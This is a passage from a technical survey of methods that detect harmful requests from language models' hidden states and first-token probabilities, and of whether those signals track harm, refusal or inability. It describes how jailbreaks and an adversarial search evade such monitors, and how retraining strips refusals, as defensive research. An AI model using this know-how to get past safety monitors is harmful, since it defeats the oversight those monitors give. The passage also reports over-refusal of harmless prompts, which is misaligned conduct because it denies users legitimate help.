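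Doda could locate the original request inside the template for 279 of the missed jailbreaks. In all 279, the same probe gave an unsafe verdict at the request's own tokens but a safe one at the end. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the model represented the harm at the request and no longer did by the end, because the probe was trained only on final tokens and easily gives high scores at other positions. Using its highest score over all positions flagged every jailbreak, but also every harmless look-alike. On Llama, the look-alikes' scores averaged 0.229 at the last token, while their highest scores averaged 0.998.

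The method in the last two columns follows the whole sequence instead of looking for one high score. It compresses each hidden state to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, which are simple statistical models of sequences, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. The score is

(ln p(sequence | harmful) − ln p(sequence | harmless)) / number of tokens.

If the two log-probabilities are −2,000 and −2,050 for 25 tokens, the score is 2, in favour of harmful. Doda set the threshold using only plain prompts, so the gain on jailbreaks did not come from training on them. The gain could still depend partly on the templates' length and style. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector.

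### Putting names to hidden states

A probe returns only a score. Sparse autoencoders can come closer to describing a hidden state in words. These small networks learn to convert a hidden state into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given token, and to rebuild the hidden state from that list. A person or another model then names a feature based on the texts that activate it.

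Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, use such features to turn Qwen3Guard, which normally judges a finished text, into a streaming monitor. They need labels for whole texts but not for separate tokens. For each text, they record a feature's highest activation, then rate the feature by

s = (mean in unsafe texts − mean in safe texts) / (standard deviation in unsafe texts + standard deviation in safe texts).

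Suppose a feature averages 3.0 in unsafe texts and 0.5 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5. Its rating is the difference between the averages divided by the sum of the standard deviations, or 2.5 / 2.0 = 1.25. NExT-Guard keeps the features with the highest ratings, typically 32. At each new token, it multiplies each feature's activation by its rating and adds the results to get a risk score. An activation of 4 for the feature above would contribute 5. NExT-Guard stops the reply when the score exceeds a threshold, and an engineer can list which features raised it above that threshold.

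On replies from three datasets, NExT-Guard had an average F1 score of 84.3, compared with 77.7 for the guard it reads. The entire gain came from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the original guard 63.2. The original guard did better on the other two datasets, with 84.8 against 81.2 and 85.1 against 82.9. NExT-Guard and the original guard may apply different definitions of harm, since NExT-Guard selects its features using labelled public benchmarks.

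To interpret the features, Fang and colleagues test how well each one alone identifies a category such as violence or privacy. This test measures correlation, and a feature's name can still suggest too much. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* gives an example from layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B. After seeing examples of where the feature was active, GPT-5.4 Mini described it as a request for harmful or abusive content when it appeared at the end of a prompt, and as safety framing or refusal-style wording when it appeared within a reply. The feature depended heavily on phrasing. It was active at 56.1% of the first four positions when Qwen's reply repeated its usual refusal opening, but at only 26.3% when the reply opened with a different refusal phrase. A reviewer who knew the feature as "harmful request" might conclude that the second group of requests was less harmful, though both groups came from the same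 set of prompts.

Another approach is to translate the hidden state into words while allowing for what later layers do to it. The logit lens treats an earlier hidden state as if it were already in the form that the output layer expects, which can distort the result. The Jacobian lens applies an average correction:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. J records how a small change in that layer's hidden state changes the last one, averaged over many texts and positions. Suppose later layers in the toy model simply swap the two numbers in the hidden state. An earlier state of (2.5, 0.5) will become (0.5, 2.5), the state for the harmful request. Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "Sorry" a logit of −2 at the earlier layer, while the Jacobian lens gives it 2, its value at the output.

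In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) use this lens at the last token of the prompt. They count how many of the 100 highest-ranked tokens at each layer fall into each of six word lists: safety, compliance, evasion, softening, hedging and harm. A second version gives more weight to higher ranks by dividing each match by log₂(rank + 1), so a word ranked first counts as 1, third as 0.5 and 100th as 0.15. They add the counts over all layers and calculate the AUC of the safety count for separating dangerous prompts from harmless ones with alarming vocabulary.

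The measure distinguished strong from weak internal safety mechanisms in the six models that Prosvirnin and colleagues tested, and it also detected effects of storing a model's weights at lower precision. The word lists contain only tokens that appeared in readings of those six models, so they may miss words that are common in a new model's readings. The 100 tokens represent ideas that the hidden state could lead the model to express later, whereas a top-k list from the output layer forecasts the next word. A model can therefore have many safety words in its middle layers and still open its reply with "Sure" and give a harmful answer.

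## Whether the signal tracks harm, refusal or inability

Most tests of these detectors use harmful requests that the model usually refuses and harmless requests that it usually answers. On such prompts, a detector that only predicts refusals looks like a detector of harm. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and 5 of 100 harmless ones. A detector that flags exactly the refused requests classifies 95% of the prompts correctly. If another chatbot refuses only 40 of the harmful requests and the same 5 harmless ones, this method classifies 67.5% correctly and misses the 60 harmful requests that the chatbot answers.

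### Four combinations of request and response

| Request | Response | Pure harm signal | Pure refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | High | High |
| Harmful | Complies | High | Low |
| Harmless | Refuses | Low | High |
| Harmless | Complies | Low | Low |

Only answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones can tell the two signals apart. A real signal may be a mixture, and the average scores in the four groups give a rough measure of its parts:

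harm effect = ½ × [(HR − NR) + (HC − NC)],

refusal effect = ½ × [(HR − HC) + (NR − NC)],

where H means harmful, N harmless, R refused and C complied. If a signal averages 0.9 on all harmful requests and 0.1 on all harmless ones, its harm effect is 0.8 and its refusal effect is zero.

A model may refuse a harmless request because it mistakes the request for a harmful one, because it is following an operator's rule, or because it lacks something it needs, such as an attachment. A signal that tracks only safety refusals would be low in the last case, while one that tracks refusals of any kind would be high.

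### Refusals with no harm in the request

Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, wanted to save computation by recognising boilerplate replies after one generation step. They collected about 3,000 chats in four classes: harmful requests, thanks, greetings and ordinary chat. They recorded the log-probabilities of the reply's first token for each chat, then classified each chat using the three most similar ones. On three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the F1 score for the refusal class was at least 0.997. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash returned only 20 log-probabilities, but their scores were 0.987 and 0.995.

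These scores don't separate harm from refusal, because each label depends on where the prompt came from. A chat that ends with a request from AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts, counts as a refusal whether or not the model refused it.

The ordinary chats closest to the refusals came from Alpaca, a set of instructions that sometimes have a separate input, such as a text to summarise. Kainan and Zychlinski kept only the instructions, which left some prompts incomplete, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese." Most of these chats had incomplete prompts. The model can't do the task, and the start of its explanation resembles the start of a safety refusal. For example, *SDialog* uses "I" as its proxy for refusal, but "I" can begin both "I don't see a sentence to translate" and "I can't help with that".

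Kainan and Zychlinski also asked each small model for a Black Forest cake recipe, with and without a system prompt that forbade giving one. With the ban, the first-token log-probabilities moved closer to those of the refusals. The request was equally harmless both times, so a signal that tracked only harm should not have moved. They show this for only one request, on a two-dimensional plot that can distort distances, but they mention similar results for others.

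The classifier probably labelled most incomplete prompts "chat" rather than harmful, since it made only about 10 to 20 mistakes in 3,000 chats on the small models. This is perhaps because the nearest neighbours of incomplete prompts included other incomplete prompts. The full distribution may therefore distinguish inability from a safety refusal. A score based on a few refusal tokens, or on distance from the average refusal, could lose that distinction.

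The two kinds of refusal also look alike inside the model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set has a question about something fictional or unsupported, a question that the model should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. For each kind of refusal, subtracting the average hidden state for the answerable prompts from the average for the refused prompts gives a direction. In six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79.

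A probe trained on the safety prompts classified 80 to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but a probe trained on the knowledge prompts classified only 58 to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A detector built from safety refusals is therefore likely to react when a model lacks information.

Different reasons for refusing became distinguishable mainly in the last layers. In a version of Llama-3-8B, the logit lens showed that the part shared by the two directions raises the logits of "sorry" and "regret" and lowers those of "sure" and "certainly". The difference between the directions separates words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". A list of apologies mostly captures the shared part, so adding words about law or missing information might help to tell the refusals apart. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*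 (2026) finds a similar grouping across 11 kinds of refusal, with the directions for refusals based on safety or content policy more similar to each other than to the directions for refusals caused by limited abilities or an underspecified request.

### Separate directions for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared all four combinations using hidden states. They had noticed that removing the markers that the chat format adds after the user's text can make a chat model stop refusing a harmful request. They therefore looked at both the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, after those markers.

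At each position, they formed one cluster from refused harmful requests and another from answered harmless ones. They then checked which cluster was closer to the refused harmless requests and which was closer to the answered harmful ones.

| Prompts | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
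| Harmless, refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Hidden states at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model refused. The model calculates its first-token probabilities at the end of the prompt, which is a reason to expect the probabilities of refusal tokens to track refusal more than harm. Hidden states at the end of the prompt may still contain information about harm, since clustering shows only which difference is larger.

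Zhao and colleagues then changed the hidden states using a harmfulness direction taken from the end of the request and a refusal direction taken from the end of the prompt. Adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so refusals alone could not show whether the directions had different roles. The researchers therefore appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." This reverses the usual meaning of the answers, so a harmful request should get an agreeable word and a harmless one should get "No". The table shows the pattern with two of their examples.

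| Request | Change to the hidden states | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Add refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Add refusal direction | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement of the request. The refusal direction produced "No" even for the bomb, although "No" meant that the request was harmless. The researchers suggest, in replies to readers of their forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, that this direction mostly elicits refusal words directly. They leave open whether models have any broader concept of declining to answer.

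The last row also points to a risk in asking a protected model to grade a request. If "No" means harmless, a stronger tendency to refuse could lower the harm score. Asking both whether the request is harmful and whether it is harmless, much as SelfGrader grades both malice and benignness, could reveal this.

Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions in Llama 2. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong. Training a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on its internal harm signal. A detector based on that signal correctly classified 75% of persuasion jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. For the retrained model, the probability of "Sorry" would probably give a much lower estimate of harm, although the requests and the model's representation of them had hardly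 changed.

The separation between a model's internal directions for harm and refusal depends on the layer and the model. *HARC* (2026) finds that they are closely linked in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and furthest apart in the late ones. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between them in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open reasoning model. Of the four models it compares, two seem to base refusals on harm, one responds to moral content more broadly, and the fourth is unclear. Even an accurate measure of refusal tendency may therefore mean different things in different models.

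### Different kinds of harm

The relation between harm and refusal may also vary with the type of request. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 11 risk categories in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each category, they compared 100 harmful prompts with closely matched harmless ones, such as a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis indoors and the same request for tomatoes. The difference between the two sets' average hidden states gives a direction for the category, and a mixture of all the categories gives a general harm direction.

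They then removed the general part from each category's direction:

residual = v − (v · g)g,

where v is the category's direction and g is the general direction scaled to length 1. If v is (3, 1) and g is (1, 0), the residual is (0, 1). This leaves whatever distinguishes, for example, fraud from harm in general.

Park and colleagues added each residual to the hidden states of 100 harmless requests and asked the model the reversed question from Zhao's experiment. They separately counted how often each residual made the model refuse. In Qwen, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals on 1.0% of requests. The residual for illegal activity raised that share by 5.1 points and caused refusals on 7.1% of requests.

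The three models ranked residuals similarly by how harmful they made a request seem (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97), but less similarly by how many refusals they caused (0.59 to 0.80). Within each model, residuals with a larger effect on the harm judgement usually caused more refusals too. The Qwen example is an exception to this fairly strong trend.

If the exceptions also hold for real requests, the same probability of "Sorry" could indicate more harm in a hateful message than in a question about drugs. One threshold on refusal tokens would then miss more of the hateful messages. But the experiment deliberately removes general harm, which may be the main reason models refuse hateful requests in practice. An operator can test this more directly by comparing refusal-token scores across categories of real harmful requests.

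### A harm signal in a diffusion language model

The November 2026 study *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues) reports scores for all four combinations. It studies diffusion language models, which start with every position in the reply masked and fill them in over many steps. These models therefore have hidden states for the reply before generating any words. Hazimeh and colleagues averaged the last layer's hidden states over the reply positions and trained a linear classifier on them to predict whether the request was harmful. Their full detector also includes a classifier that reads the prompt, but the scores below come from the reply classifier alone.

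| Request and response | Prompts | Average score | Median | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 710 | 0.9484 | 0.9999 | 0.9362 | 1.0000 |
| Harmful, answered | 1,575 | 0.8114 | 0.9984 | 0.0607 | 1.0000 |
| Harmless, refused | 22 | 0.2615 | 0.0079 | 0.0000 | 0.9171 |
| Harmless, answered | 698 | 0.0230 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0009 |

The medians are close to what a signal that tracked only harm would produce. The median score is 0.9984 for harmful requests that the model is about to answer and 0.0079 for harmless requests that it is about to refuse. The averages fit this pattern less well, giving a harm effect of 0.74 and a refusal effect of 0.19 under the formulas above.

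The refusal effect comes partly from a few refused harmless prompts with very high scores. The 22 refused harmless prompts average 0.26, the same as if nearly six scored 1 and the rest scored 0. Hazimeh and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the classifier measures harm alone. The classifier also misses some harmful requests that were answered, since about a tenth of that group scored 0.06 or less.

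All 22 refused harmless prompts seem to come from XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The main model, LLaDA-8B, refused 22 of the 180 XSTest prompts (12.22%) and none of the science, mathematics and programming questions. Alarming words alone often left the score near zero, so they may not fully explain the refused prompts' high scores. Only about 70 of the 698 answered prompts scored above 0.0009, so more than half of the 158 answered XSTest prompts scored no higher than that.

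Hazimeh and colleagues trained the classifier on plain requests, without jailbreaks, that were labelled for harm. LLaDA refuses most plain harmful requests, so the classifier could have learnt to predict refusals instead. Its high scores on harmful requests that LLaDA answered are good evidence that it mostly did not. They do not show that LLaDA's replies depend on the information the classifier uses.

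The scores also don't show that the probability of "Sorry" carries the same signal. Training could set the classifier's weights on thousands of numbers to match the harm labels, but the weights for "Sorry" are already fixed in the output layer. The classifier also averages over 256 positions of a reply, while an ordinary chat model calculates its first-token probabilities from one position. A full set of logits may well contain a harm signal, since the output layer loses little of the last hidden state, but Hazimeh and colleagues did not test output probabilities.

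### The same question for output probabilities

Lee and colleagues come closer to testing them. Their detector, LADE, keeps the 500 tokens whose average probability of coming first in a reference model's response differs most between harmful and harmless requests. For each new request, it rescales those tokens' probabilities to add up to 1 and blocks the request if its average distance to the five most similar known harmful requests is small enough.

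Refusal tokens alone worked much less evenly across six models than the larger set did, and especially badly on Mistral and Qwen2. The larger set also caught many requests that the model would have answered, on which a pure refusal signal should be low. Gemma-7B-it answered 438 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench without a defence and 29 with LADE, so LADE blocked about 93% of the requests that the model would otherwise have answered.

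Some of the labels behind this comparison may be wrong. According to the same automatic judge, Llama-3-8B answered 316 of the 520 AdvBench requests but only 15 of 300 from another harmful set, a surprisingly large difference. An answered request can also have a raised probability of refusal, as in the toy model, so the signal may still come from a hidden tendency to refuse.

Another experiment is ambiguous in the same way. Llama-3-8B refused 234 of the 253 harmful requests that Lee and colleagues used to choose tokens. When they used only the 19 that it answered, 87.8% of the chosen tokens stayed the same and LADE caught the same share of new harmful requests, 96.5%. Some of the overlap follows from the method, because if "Here" is common for harmless requests and rare for harmful ones, it will be chosen whichever harmful requests they use.

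Lee and colleagues also compared a base model with its chat version, which the work on MULI did not do. MULI had worked to some extent even on a model without refusal training, but LADE's average accuracy was 68.4% on Gemma-7B and 94.0% on Gemma-7B-it. They attribute the gain to safety training, but chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions and open its replies in standard ways, which could also explain the gain. LADE was also erratic on the base model, where it caught 80% of one harmful set but none of AdvBench, and flagged 61% of XSTest's harmless questions. It may have been grouping requests by their form.

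LADE also classified more than 99% of harmful requests correctly when the requests told the model to begin with "Sure, here is". This instruction should suppress refusal words, so the detector may have picked up a signal of harm. But it could also have reacted to the instruction itself, since the test included no harmless requests with the same instruction. Lee and colleagues also tuned the settings for each model, which further weakens the evidence.

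### Mistaking refusals for danger and compliance for safety

The most common error may be to treat every likely refusal as a dangerous request. Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its model refuses 950 of those and declines 2% of the harmless ones because a file is missing, the task is beyond its abilities or the operator's rules forbid it. Flagging every refusal would produce 950 correct alarms and 19,980 false ones, so only about one alarm in 22 would be correct.

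In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) ranked the whole vocabulary by how strongly each word moves a model's hidden state towards refusal. In eight models, inserting a higher-ranked word made refusal more likely, and one such word could be enough to make a model refuse a harmless prompt. Swapping the word that moved the state most for a synonym made the models answer more of both the harmless and the harmful prompts. A refusal score may therefore change when a user rephrases a request without changing what it asks for.

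LADE raises false alarms on sensitive topics even though it uses many more tokens than a refusal list. Across six models, it flagged 3.1 to 13.7% of harmless health questions and up to 12.1% of harmless cybersecurity prompts. Lee and colleagues don't report how many of these the models would have refused, so the errors could come from the topic, the models' tendency to refuse or both.

The opposite error is to treat a low chance of refusal as a sign of safety. If someone retrains the service's model so that it refuses only 50 of the 1,000 harmful requests, the number of correct alarms falls from 950 to 50. The traffic would look safer on a chart of refusal probabilities, although users would be getting 950 harmful answers instead of 50.

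Even without retraining, a model can recognize harm but fail to refuse when a user writes in another language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that this often happens in languages with little training data. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual model in which harmful and harmless prompts differ most at layer 9. The change that accompanies a refusal is nearly unrelated to that difference and is much larger by layer 18. The model can therefore detect harm in several languages but refuse more reliably in some than in others.

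An attacker can also deliberately make a model comply while hiding the signal. When Lee and colleagues searched for text that would both make Llama-3-8B comply and move its first-token probabilities away from those of the harmful examples, LADE caught 24 of 50 requests, compared with all 50 under the ordinary version of the attack.

Separate scores for harm and refusal help with both errors. If the harm score is high but the refusal probability is low, the system has reason to stop the reply. It may only need to ask the user to attach a missing file when the harm score is low and the refusal probability is high. Testing such a system requires prompts from all four combinations of high and low scores, including incomplete requests and harmless requests formatted like attacks.

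Refusal rates also can't show what needs repair. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) considers harmful requests disguised by an encoding. If the encoding prevents a model from representing the harm, the model needs more or better safety data. If the model still represents the harm but doesn't refuse, the link between the two needs repair. The paper used a probe to try to distinguish these cases, but withdrew the analysis after the probe met the stricter of its standards on only two kinds of encoding.

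## Testing whether a probability reading gives the model's reasons

Suppose a chatbot's reply has a 0.7 probability of opening with "I can't" for each of three requests. One request is dangerous, one could expose the company to a lawsuit, and one asks for a stranger's address, which a privacy rule forbids the chatbot to share. An operator can predict that about 70 of 100 sampled replies to each request will open with "I can't", and that a service that always picks the most likely token will open all three replies that way. But because the probability is the same for all three requests, the operator can't use it to tell whether danger, legal risk or privacy made the refusal likely.

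The rest of the distribution may hint at the model's reasons, since Son and colleagues found that words such as "illegal" and "privacy" help to separate kinds of refusal in the last layers. But a higher probability of "illegal" means that the model is more likely to mention the law, which it can do whatever made it refuse. Habibi and colleagues measure refusal by the log-probability of "I can't" and checked this measure against 11,000 labelled replies. Their labels distinguish direct refusals from redirections, partial refusals and corrections. These categories describe the form of a reply, so refusals with different causes could get the same label.

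An invented model makes the problem concrete. Let each concern be 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't, and let

log-odds of "I can't" = −2.15 + 3 × danger + 3 × legal risk + 3 × privacy rule.

Each of the three requests raises one concern, so each has log-odds of 0.85 and a probability of 0.70. Their scores differ only after someone edits the requests.

| Request | As written | Without the danger | Without the legal risk | Without the privacy issue |
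|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Legally risky | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Private address | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

### Editing the prompt and editing the model

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human judgement can measure how convincing an explanation is but not how faithful it is, because people who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. Better user performance doesn't prove faithfulness either. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights don't show how the model reached its answer.

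Tests of faithfulness rely on assumptions about how models reason, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe without endorsing. One is that two models reason the same way if they always make the same predictions, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. MULI's unstable token weights do badly by this standard. Another is that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. An explanation therefore shouldn't switch from danger to privacy when a user swaps in a synonym and the probability stays at 0.7. Many tests also assume that some words matter more than others and that each contributes independently. If so, erasing the words that an explanation ranks highest should change the output.

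The assumption of independence can easily fail. Suppose any one concern raises the probability of refusal to 0.70, and further concerns add nothing. If a request is both dangerous and illegal, removing only the danger or only the illegality leaves the probability at 0.70, so someone who tries one edit at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.10.

Testing words in groups partly deals with this. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) replaces the embeddings of the highest-ranked words with zeros and measures how far the probability of the correct next token falls. It then keeps only those words and measures how much of the probability remains. An explanation that names two words would pass both tests if the probability of "I can't" fell from 0.70 to 0.15 without them and was 0.65 with only them. Zeroed embeddings don't occur in training, though,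 so some of any fall may come from the unusual input. Rewriting the request in ordinary language avoids this problem but usually changes several things at once.

Format is the easiest of these to overlook. Epifantsev and colleagues found that models committed to an answer letter in the middle layers when given multiple-choice questions, whereas refusal built up gradually when they were given open questions. The pattern was the same in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, even though the models refused open questions at very different rates across the three. If an experimenter replaced a dangerous open question with a harmless multiple-choice one, the probability of refusal might fall because of the format alone.

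The second kind of test changes the proposed cause inside the model. If legal risk explains a refusal, weakening the model's representation of legal risk should make the refusal less likely, and a random change of the same size should not. The comparison is needed because a random change can also have a large effect, as it did in the ForeSight experiment.

The experimenter also has to decide which output counts. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of such changes with a first-token margin,

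G = ln Σ exp(z), over refusal openers − ln Σ exp(z), over compliance openers,

where z is a token's logit. This is the log of the ratio between the two groups' total probabilities, so a single very likely opener counts for more than it does in TLO's average. The margin suits Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the models tested, because all 300 of its refusals opened with "I'm" and none of its 180 compliant answers began with "I". But the paper scores complete replies separately and warns that control over the logits doesn't imply control over behaviour. If an intervention lowers G from 6 to 2, it has reduced the odds of a refusal opener by a factor of about 55, yet the model will still open with a refusal nearly nine times in ten.

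### Why one token and not another

Both tests need a proposed cause to check. Contrastive attribution is one way to find candidates. It treats the probability as the thing to be explained and traces it back to the words of the prompt. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give the example of GPT-2 completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution tends to pick out the last word, "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but this doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying" or "walking". Contrastive attribution picks out "dog" as the important word for preferring "barking" to "crying", and "stop" for preferring it to "walking".

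The simplest version erases one word at a time and compares the effects on the two tokens:

score(word) = (fall in the logit of token A) − (fall in the logit of token B).

The invented numbers below describe a model that tends to refuse the harmless question "How can I kill a Python process?" Token A is "I", which starts a refusal, and token B is "Sure".

| Word erased | Logit of "I" | Logit of "Sure" | Fall in "I" | Contrastive score |
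|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 5.0 | | |
| How | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| kill | 4.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Python | 7.0 | 4.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |

"How" is the most important word when only the logit of "I" is considered. But it supports both openings equally, so it doesn't explain the choice between them. Comparing the two openings' logits shows that "kill" favours refusal and "Python" favours an answer.

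Erasing the words of a long prompt one at a time is slow, so Yin and Neubig also use gradients, which estimate each word's effect from how much the two logits change when its embedding changes slightly. In their tests, contrastive attribution tended to outperform ordinary attribution by more when the relevant word was farther from the predicted one. That should help with refusals, because the chat format puts markers between the user's request and the first word of the reply.

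Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient explanations and 65.6% with contrastive ones. By Jacovi and Goldberg's criteria, this small gain shows that the explanations are useful, not that they are faithful. Another test checked whether the explanations highlight the words that determine the grammar, such as "teenagers" for the choice between "themselves" and "herself". A faithful explanation would fail this test if GPT-2 had relied on some other clue.

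The same analysis can be run on newer models, but there is often no suitable pair of tokens to compare. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in mathematics, programming, following instructions and long tasks with tools. They looked for the token where each answer first went wrong and an alternative that would have corrected it, and required the two logits to differ by more than 1. About 200 of the 926 mistakes met these conditions, with the share ranging from 17% to 41% across benchmarks. The attributions were informative for some of these mistakes but not for others. They did not study refusals. "I" and "Sure" seem an obvious pair for that case, but the comparison stops working if a compliant reply also opens with "I".

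*EVOREFUSE* (2025) applies gradient attribution to Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmless requests. In a request for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour, the two quoted words had a disproportionate influence. Across the test prompts, words such as "Manipulate", "Exploit" and "Fraud" scored highest. The paper concludes that the model relies on alarming words and largely ignores their context. Gradients alone are weak evidence for this, because they describe the effect of tiny changes to a word's embedding, not of removing the word. *Which Words a Model Fears* provides more direct evidence, since replacing the most influential word with a synonym made models refuse less often.

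Even a correct attribution to "explode" doesn't explain why the word makes the model refuse. The model could refuse because explosions are dangerous, because making explosives is illegal, or because "explode" was common in the requests it learnt to refuse. Identifying the concern behind the refusal requires a method other than attribution to the prompt.

### A decoder that names a reason

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind ProbGuard, trained a system to describe such concerns in words in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. An encoder reads hidden states from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and keeps only the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts at each token. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with a small trained addition, receives only these concepts and a question that the encoder has not been given, then writes an answer. An engineer can therefore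 trace any answer to a short list of concepts, each with an automatically written description.

The two parts were trained together to predict how passages of web text continue. The decoder was then trained on questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as the user's marital status. It was not trained on reasons for refusing.

Huang and colleagues gave 50 harmful prompts to Llama, which consistently refused, usually citing user safety. They asked the decoder, "Is the assistant more concerned about the user or itself?" About half the time, the decoder's answers attributed the refusal to legal liability. A concept associated with legal contexts was among the most active on 48 of the 50 prompts.

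Huang and colleagues warn that neither account is easy to check, and they can't readily tell whether a model refuses out of concern for safety or because of legal consequences. They treat the active concept as independent evidence that legal concerns are present in Llama's representations, which is a weaker claim than saying those concerns caused the refusals.

Even that claim depends on a loose description, because the concept's label covers full stops and references to future events as well as legal or formal contexts and circumstances of responsibility. The concept could be active on many harmless prompts, but the paper doesn't report how often it was. The concept also doesn't determine the decoder's answer. If the decoder named liability on 25 prompts, the concept was still active on at least 23 of the 25 where it didn't.

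The question was also leading, because it offers two options and the word "itself" suggests an answer about liability. The decoder is a language model, so it may have learned from general text that companies worry about lawsuits over bomb instructions, and may give that reason once it detects a harmful request. A fairer test would ask what the assistant is concerned about, without offering options. In separate experiments on jailbreaks, Huang and colleagues found that the decoder's answers were sensitive to the wording of the question.

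Unlike the refusals, another of their examples is supported by causal evidence. Llama often states that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When they asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder's output included times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Several of the same researchers had earlier found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error. The corresponding test for refusals would be to weaken the legal concept and measure the probability of "I can't".

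Researchers can also test a decoder on behaviour whose cause they created themselves. Huang and colleagues asked Llama for large prime numbers that it hadn't memorised, and put the answer in the prompt as a shortcut. When they asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a calculation, while the decoder revealed the shortcut far more often than Llama did. Kainan and Zychlinski's experiment, which banned a cake recipe in the system prompt, could provide a similar test for refusals. A decoder would be wrong if it attributed the refusal to danger in the recipe rather than to the ban.

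### Refusals that state no reason

A decoded reason can be compared with a stated one only if the model gives a reason. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to sort the refusals by the reason given in the reply. GPT-5.5's labels matched those of human coders on 72 of 77 refusals.

| Reason stated in the reply | What it includes | Share of refusals |
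|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The act is harmful, improper or illegal, or risks breaking the law | 70% |
| None | No substantive reason | 23% |
| Policy | The model's own rules, guidelines or programming | 6% |
| Capacity | Missing access, tools, knowledge or abilities | 1% |

The shares vary widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that the concept decoder reads, gave no reason in 77% of its refusals, which seems to conflict with the observation that Llama usually cites user safety. The two studies used different prompts, and they may also differ on whether a passing mention of safety counts as a reason.

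These categories are too broad for the three requests at the start of this section. Refusals that cite danger and refusals that cite the risk of breaking the law both count as ethical. A refusal to give out an address could count as ethics if the reply calls it an invasion of privacy, or as policy if the reply mentions a company rule. Li and colleagues wanted to know how refusals treat the user, so it mattered whether the model objects to the request itself or cites a rule. Their labels describe what a model wrote, which may differ from what made it refuse. When a model writes only "I can't help with that", the reply can't be used to check a decoder's explanation that the model refused because of liability.

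### Restoring a refusal from inside

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) uses interventions to explain individual jailbreaks. Its method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It then looks for a small set of changes to the model's hidden states on the jailbreak that make the model refuse.

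LOCA measures progress by comparing the first-token distribution on the original request, p, with the one on the altered jailbreak, q:

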